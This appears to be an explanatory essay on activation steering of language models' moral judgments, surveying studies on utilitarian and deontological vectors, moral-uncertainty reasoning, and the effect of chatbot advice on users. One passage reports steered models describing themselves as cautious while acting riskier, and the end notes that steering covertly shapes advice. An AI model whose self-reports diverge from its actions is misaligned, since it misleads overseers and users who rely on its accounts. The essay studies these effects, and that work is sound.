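The researchers steered only one of the 22 models, Llama-3.1-8B. For each kind of context, they averaged the differences between the model's activations with and without the context, giving more weight to dilemmas in which the context had made the model more willing to break the rule. They added the resulting vector at every token and then rescaled the residual stream to its original length.

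On 32 new dilemmas with the context included, each one-unit increase in the steering coefficient raised the probability of breaking the rule by an average of 2.2 percentage points for benefits, 2.6 for suffering and 1.7 for relationships. Over the full range from −5 to 5, the increase was 17 to 26 points. Strong negative steering cancelled and even reversed the average effect of the context.

This is better evidence of a changed verdict than a shift toward "acceptable", because both options are actions. The evaluation also swapped the order of the two actions and asked the question in three formats, so a preference for the letter A or B should largely cancel out. But an average change of 10 points can come from many reversed choices or from none, depending on how close the probabilities were to 50%.

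The vectors may also represent a general willingness to break rules. When the researchers used them on the original dilemmas, without the extra context, the rule-breaking action became 2.0 to 2.8 points more likely per unit, about as much as with the context. They paired each vector only with its own kind of context, so the results can't show whether the vector for benefits affects reasoning about benefits more than the vector for suffering does. Xu and Sun's competing-target test would suit this experiment.

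The prompts used for comparison come close to steering the model between deontology and utilitarianism. To reduce the effect of benefits, the researchers told the model to focus on ethical rules and legal limits and not to speculate about a "greater good". To increase it, they told the model to choose whatever minimized harm. The instruction about rules lowered the probability of rule breaking more than the strongest negative steering did, but the strongest positive steering raised it more than the instruction about harm did. For suffering and relationships, steering had a larger effect than prompting in both directions.

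Steering lowered scores by one to three points on the ETHICS benchmark and on tests of general knowledge and everyday reasoning. It worked much better when applied at every token than at the last prompt token alone. Shi and Liga and Yu edited only the last token, so they may have underestimated how much a vector can change a verdict.

### When reasons and choices move separately

Changing a model's reasons through steering may not change its choices. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save, in 640 versions of the problem. In one condition the models reasoned before choosing, and in the other they chose first and explained afterward. A judge model sorted the reasons into 16 types, eight classed as consequentialist and eight as deontological.

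When the models chose first and then explained their choice, about 62% of their reasons were consequentialist, compared with 53% when they reasoned first. But they favored the larger group less when they chose first, scoring 0.64 rather than 0.79 on a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group.

The classification may explain part of this, because it counts a person's past or future contribution to society as a consequentialist reason. A model that saves one doctor instead of five criminals can then give a consequentialist justification for saving fewer people, although a utilitarian would also have to count the five lives. The labels are too broad to show whether a model applied utilitarianism, but the result is still grounds for caution about inferring a model's choice from the type of reason it gives.

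Samway and colleagues also found that, across models, the kinds of reasons a model gave before choosing predicted how often it saved the larger group better than the kinds it gave afterward. One of the strongest predictors of saving more people was an appeal to the equal value of every life, which the classification counts as deontological. Yuan and colleagues ask for the verdict first, so they measure reasons given after the choice, which were the weaker predictor in Samway and colleagues' comparison.

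In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) used steering to separate what models say about themselves from how they act when taking risks. They steered four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the same vectors when a model filled in personality questionnaires as when it played two simulated gambling games. In one game, the model decided how many cards to turn over at the risk of hitting a losing one. In the other, it decided how far to pump up a balloon that could burst.

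Some vectors came from personality descriptions, such as that of a person who seeks thrills and adventure. These changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but did not change the gambling choices in any of the 40 combinations tested. An effect counted only if it clearly exceeded the effects of random vectors. Vectors that came from the models' own choices in the games changed the gambling choices in all 16 combinations, but had only weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaire answers.

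Vectors from direct instructions, such as an order to turn over as many cards as possible, often affected both. Much of their effect on the choices came from cues such as words for large quantities. After the researchers removed these cues from the vectors, only 32% of that effect remained.

Kocielnik and colleagues combined one vector for questionnaire answers with one for choices, and could move answers and choices in the same direction. When they reversed the questionnaire vector, the model's stated and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, so a steered model can describe itself as cautious while taking more risks. Before the reversal, the two moved in opposite directions in 8.5% of cases.

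These were choices in games described in text, and risk-taking is not a moral theory. But Xu and Sun's vectors resemble the ones built from personality descriptions, because they come from prompts that describe how to reason and not from the model's own verdicts. A vector built from a model's verdicts might change them more reliably. In the context-sensitivity study, giving more weight to dilemmas in which the model's choice had shifted produced stronger vectors than a plain average, which offers some support for this.

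However, such vectors may be narrow. In the gambling experiment, vectors from one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other, so a vector built from verdicts about lying might have little effect on verdicts about breaking a promise.

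## What a steered answer shows about right and wrong

Suppose a model set to 60% utilitarianism answers that Anna may lie to Tom, and gives welfare as its reason. This answer does not show that the model is a utilitarian, or that utilitarian reasoning produced the verdict. Nor does it show that a verdict anyone can adjust is unfounded, or that 60/40 is a sensible compromise between two respectable theories. Steering can, however, provide evidence on narrower questions.

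### From a named framework to a theory the model holds

A committed act utilitarian judges even unfamiliar cases by their effect on welfare, accepts the unwelcome results and rejects rules that conflict with this test. A philosophy student can write a good Kantian essay without being committed to Kant's theory in this way, and so can a model that follows an instruction. The essay shows only that its writer can argue from the theory. Xu and Sun accordingly treat their scores as measures of the reasoning an answer expresses, not of the model's internal reasoning.

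Endorsing a general principle is weak evidence too, even in people. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, note that many people like the idea of promoting everyone's happiness until they see that it could require killing one patient to give organs to five others. People without philosophical training who endorse abstract utilitarian principles also don't tend to reject the opposing deontological ones. Yuan and colleagues made Llama-2 choose between respecting rights and maximizing welfare, so they could not have detected whether it endorsed both.

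A model's unsteered answers across many cases are better evidence of its own tendencies than its steered answers, because no edit helped to produce them. Chiu et al. (2026), in *MoReBench*, found that models favour some theories, including act utilitarianism and Kantian deontology, perhaps as a side effect of training. But a measurement of one disposition can also pick up related ones. Xu and Sun therefore argue that anyone who claims a model holds a value should compare that value with a competing one, as their test does for steering vectors.

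### From a verdict to the framework behind it

Philosophers who reject utilitarianism often agree with its verdicts. In one version of the trolley problem, a driver can let a runaway trolley kill five workmen or steer it onto a track where it will kill one. A utilitarian would steer. Berker (2009) points out in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* that nearly all deontologists think steering is permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson, the philosopher who named the problem, later argued that the driver may turn the trolley but a bystander at a switch may not, although the same lives are at stake.

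Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, asked two OpenAI models from 2024 about the trolley problem and the footbridge problem, where only pushing a large man onto the track will stop the trolley. Each model answered each question 1,000 times. GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever in 41.5% of its answers and never recommended pushing the man. The other model, o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, recommended pulling the lever in 99.2% of its answers and pushing the man in 40.1%.

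Pfeffer and colleagues call this a shift toward utilitarianism. The footbridge result is the better evidence, because deontologists typically forbid the push. But "yes" was the utilitarian answer to both questions, and the prompt allowed only a yes or no and a count of the deaths. A model that had merely become more likely to answer yes would have produced the same pattern.

One theory can also support opposite verdicts. Suppose Tom has a terrible haircut and asks Anna whether she likes it. An act utilitarian may favour a kind lie if it does slightly more good than the truth. A rule utilitarian may forbid it, because compliments would be worthless if everyone lied whenever it seemed slightly better. Duties can also conflict. If Anna has promised to keep Tom's sister's address secret, and staying silent when asked would reveal it, she has to lie or break the promise. W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century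 deontologist, held that we should follow whichever duty is weightier in the circumstances, while Kant held that lying is always wrong.

A utilitarian's verdict on Anna's lie also depends on what Tom intends to do. Steering could therefore reverse the model's verdict by changing its prediction of what Tom will do, without changing the relative weight it gives to welfare and duty.

People can approve of sacrificing someone because they care less about everyone. Kahane and colleagues note that several studies link "utilitarian" answers to sacrificial dilemmas with psychopathy. One researcher who analysed such answers explained in a comment on Minds Online, a philosophy site, that psychopaths were less sensitive to both consequences and moral norms, and more willing to act regardless of either. A steering vector that only made harm count less in a model's answers could therefore produce the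 same verdicts as one that made welfare count more.

### Why psychologists measure two inclinations

Psychologists used to count how often people accepted harm for a greater benefit. On that measure, a more utilitarian score is automatically a less deontological one, as with the utilitarian token share. *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) instead estimated the two inclinations separately, using process dissociation, a method from memory research.

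The method uses two versions of each dilemma. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) describes a driver who can avoid hitting a mother and child only by swerving into an old woman. This version is incongruent because swerving would save more lives, but an aversion to causing harm counts against it. In the congruent version, the driver would swerve into a group of children instead, so both the number of lives and the aversion to causing harm count against swerving.

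Let U be the probability that concern for outcomes determines the answer. If it does not, aversion to harm determines the answer with probability D, and otherwise the person accepts the harm. The probabilities of rejecting the harm are then

R_congruent = U + (1 − U)D

R_incongruent = (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves U, and dividing the second by 1 − U gives D:

U = R_congruent − R_incongruent

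D = R_incongruent / (1 − U)

Suppose an unsteered model rejects the harm in 86% of congruent dilemmas and 56% of incongruent ones. Then U is 0.86 − 0.56 = 0.30, and D is 0.56/(1 − 0.30) = 0.80. The table adds two invented steering vectors, A and B.

| | Congruent harm rejected | Incongruent harm rejected | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 86% | 56% | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Vector A | 90% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
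| Vector B | 70% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.57 |

Vector A makes the model give more weight to outcomes. Vector B only weakens its objection to harm, so the model accepts harm more often even where harm makes the outcome worse. A researcher who used only incongruent dilemmas would miss this difference and call the vectors equally utilitarian.

In people, the two inclinations respond to different things. Conway and Gawronski found that giving people a second mental task lowered U but not D, while a manipulation designed to increase empathy raised D but not U. A re-analysis of 40 studies by Friesdorf, Conway and Gawronski (2015), *Gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas*, found a correlation of only 0.10 between the inclinations, according to Ludwig and colleagues. If they were opposite ends of one scale, the correlation across people would be strongly negative. In Ludwig and colleagues' own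 experiments, D rose and U fell when the harm was a means to the benefit and not a side effect, and a single scale, the share of accepted harms, could not separate the two changes.

The method would need an extra control for language models. A general push toward answering "acceptable" that lowers both rejection rates equally leaves U unchanged and reduces D. Vector B fits this pattern, since both its rates are 16 points below the unsteered ones. Changing the question to "Is the harm unacceptable?" in half of the dilemmas would help to separate a change in moral judgment from a preference for a word. D is also not a measure of Kantianism, because it may reflect an emotional aversion to harm, an explicit moral principle or both, as Ludwig and colleagues explain.

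### Steering Llama 70B on the Oxford scale

Utilitarianism combines several attitudes, and ordinary people often hold some without the others. Kahane and colleagues developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure two of them. Impartial beneficence means giving everyone's welfare equal weight, even when this requires great personal sacrifice. Instrumental harm means accepting harm to innocent people when it serves the greater good. The scale has five statements on beneficence and four on harm, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis*, a study that used the scale, gives as examples a beneficence statement about a duty to sacrifice a leg to save a stranger and a harm statement about torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb.

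Scores on the two parts were independent in the general population but closely related among moral philosophers. People with more empathic concern scored higher on beneficence and lower on harm. A "utilitarian" vector could therefore make a model more generous to strangers, more willing to sacrifice them, or both.

One group of researchers steered Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on this scale and on the Greatest Good Benchmark, an expanded version for AI. They used an interpretability service to find internal features related to words such as "moral" and "altruism", then strengthened or weakened those features. Each model's score was the average of the seven possible answers, weighted by their probabilities.

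Without steering, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 both scored between 2 and 3 on instrumental harm, whereas people typically score around 4. Llama 3.3 was harder to steer, and across 59 features, its answers about instrumental harm moved less than its answers about beneficence. The features' labels were a poor guide to their effects, and two features with labels related to fairness could have quite different effects.

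The researchers suggest that Llama 3.3 has deeply embedded principles against causing harm. But it was more confident in its answers, so the small changes in its scores could correspond to larger shifts in log-odds. Comparing the log-odds shifts, with random features as a control, would be a better test.

Rewording the statements cast more doubt on this interpretation. One original statement was that manipulating and humiliating someone is permissible if it would stop him from harming countless innocents. The inverted version was that it is morally necessary to risk that harm instead. Anyone who rejects the original should accept the inverted version, so the researchers reversed its scoring. Yet with the new wording, Llama 3.3's acceptance of instrumental harm went from low to high on most items, and steering changed its answers more than it had with the original wording.

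A tendency to disagree with strong moral claims would explain the reversal. A model that answers 2 to both versions scores 2 on the original and 6 on the inverted one. The result undermines the claim that the model firmly opposes instrumental harm, but it does not show that the model accepts it.

### Whether a steerable verdict is arbitrary

Steering a model's verdict from "unacceptable" to "acceptable" shows that the verdict depends on the edited activations, as every verdict depends on some activations. It doesn't show which verdict is right. An engineer could probably edit a model's activations until it said that 2 plus 2 is 5, and its usual answer would still be right. A verdict that resists steering isn't more likely to be right either, because training can make a mistake very stable.

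It is more worrying if a verdict changes with details that have no moral importance. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) discusses earlier work that reversed models' verdicts by rewording cases without changing their moral content. Such reversals are a good reason not to rely on those models in those cases, but the cases may still have right answers, just as a sum has a right answer even when a student guesses at it.

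Philosophers have had a similar argument about brain scans. Joshua Greene and his colleagues proposed that emotional processes drive typically deontological judgments and that more deliberate reasoning drives typically utilitarian ones. Greene and Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, argued that this would be a reason to discount deontological intuitions. Berker replies that their arguments either rest on a poor inference or depend on a moral premise about which features of a case matter. In the better arguments, that premise supports the conclusion without the scans.

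The same reply applies to evidence from activations. Suppose researchers found that a deontology vector worked mainly by increasing disapproval. A critic of deontology would still have to argue that the disapproval was misplaced, and no measurement of the model could settle that. Such evidence can help once people agree on the moral premise. For example, if a model approves of an act only when it is listed as option A, we should ignore the verdict, because nobody thinks the letter matters morally.

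### Why a 60/40 setting is not a compromise

A credence is a degree of belief, such as 60% confidence that utilitarianism is true. The calibrated setting is a number the user chooses to control how often the model names each theory. It does not come from weighing the arguments for the theories, so the user can change it to 20% without learning anything new about ethics.

Even a real credence of 60% would not settle what Anna should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains the problem with an example from Frank Jackson. A doctor can treat a minor skin complaint with drug A, which will relieve it but not cure it. One of drugs B and C would cure the patient completely and the other would be fatal, but she can't tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, B and C each have an expected value of 0, while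 A has 90. She should prescribe A, although she is certain that either B or C would be better.

Some philosophers treat uncertainty between moral theories in much the same way. If p_i is the credence in theory i, and C_i(a) is how strongly that theory favours act a, they recommend the act with the highest

EC(a) = Σ_i p_i C_i(a)

Suppose Anna has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in Kant's theory. When Tom asks about his haircut, a kind lie is 1 point better than the truth under utilitarianism and 10 points worse under Kant's theory. The expected difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, so she should tell the truth. If Tom instead asks where his sister is because he means to kill her, a lie might be 100 points better under utilitarianism and still 10 points worse under Kant's theory. The expected difference is then 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56, so she should lie.

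Anna's credences are the same in both cases, but the stakes reverse the decision. The calibrated method would use the same 60/40 target for both questions, however much was at stake.

The formula requires comparing a point of wrongness in Kant's theory with a point of lost welfare, and there is no agreed way to do that. An absolute ban on lying doesn't fit a scale of 10 or 100 points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is unclear how, if at all, expected utility theory extends to uncertainty about morality itself. Even if these problems were solved, a token probability would still not be a credence.

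Compromising would also mean looking for an act that both theories can accept. Anna could refuse to answer and call the police, which does not deceive Tom and may protect his sister almost as well as a lie. Picking a theory at random for each answer skips this step. A moderate deontologist who forbids lies except to prevent a disaster combines duties with consequences, but gives a reason for the exception and applies it in every similar case.

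### What steering can show about a model's moral reasons

Researchers can use steering to test whether a model uses a consideration in reaching its verdicts, even if they disagree about which verdicts are right. They could write many versions of Anna's case that differ only in how many people the lie would help and whether she has promised to tell the truth. A utilitarian vector should make the verdict depend more on the number helped and less on the promise. If approval rose by the same amount in every version, the vector would not have changed how the model used either fact.

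In a *Nature* proposal for evaluating moral competence, Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from moral performance, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, UAB Reporter (2026). Moral performance means giving appropriate answers, while moral competence also requires basing them on morally relevant considerations. Steering a model to cite a duty doesn't establish competence, because the model might cite one whether or not the case involves it.

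Haas and colleagues recommend unfamiliar cases, since the famous ones are probably in the models' training data, along with published commentary. They also want tests to vary both relevant and irrelevant details. In a case about deceiving a spouse, the purpose is relevant, since deceit to arrange a surprise party is usually fine, but the day of the week is not. Tests should also repeat each case in several formats, because some models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

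May does not think current AI systems are morally competent, though future ones might be. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. Kilov and colleagues found some support for both views. Six models generally did better than lay people on standard moral vignettes, but several did worse when irrelevant details surrounded the important facts. Yuan and colleagues removed such details from the Reddit posts they used before steering, so their experiments don't test whether a steered model can find the morally relevant facts for itself.

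A requested perspective can be useful even if it is wrong. Anna might want the strongest Kantian objection to her lie before deciding, and a teacher might want a utilitarian reply for a class discussion, without either of them believing the theory. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar go further in *Beyond Verdicts*. They argue that thoughtful people can reasonably disagree about moral questions, so evaluators should judge how well a model reasons and how well people can steer it, instead of whether its verdicts match an answer key.

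### Influence on the people who ask

Anna may also take the answer as advice without knowing that someone chose its perspective. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed each participant one of six answers ChatGPT gave in December 2022. Three argued for sacrificing one person to save five, and three argued against it. Participants then judged either the switch or the footbridge version of the trolley problem.

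The advice changed judgments in both problems and reversed the majority view in the footbridge problem. It had almost the same effect whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a human moral adviser. Although 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, the judgments they thought they would have made followed the advice they had received. The analysis included only the 767 of 1,851 participants who later correctly identified both the adviser and the advice, so the effect may be smaller among less attentive readers.

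*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) also found, in two studies of 1,925 people, that ChatGPT's advice influenced people about as much as expert advice did. The advice did not affect every decision, and it had particular difficulty changing those based on negative emotions. Readers may also trust the advice for its quality. Scientific American reports an experiment in which 900 people rated GPT-4o's moral advice as more trustworthy and thoughtful than that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times*.

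None of these experiments used activation steering, so they don't show how much a steered answer would influence people. They do show that labelling the adviser as a chatbot does little to protect people from its influence. A label that named the chosen framework would be more informative, but only if the steered answers actually followed that framework.

Krügel and colleagues suggest that users ask a chatbot for alternative arguments. If the model is steered, the vector that shaped its advice might also weaken the arguments it gives against that advice. Anna would do better to ask a different model, or to ask the company running the service whether it steers the answers, since steering leaves no trace in the prompt.
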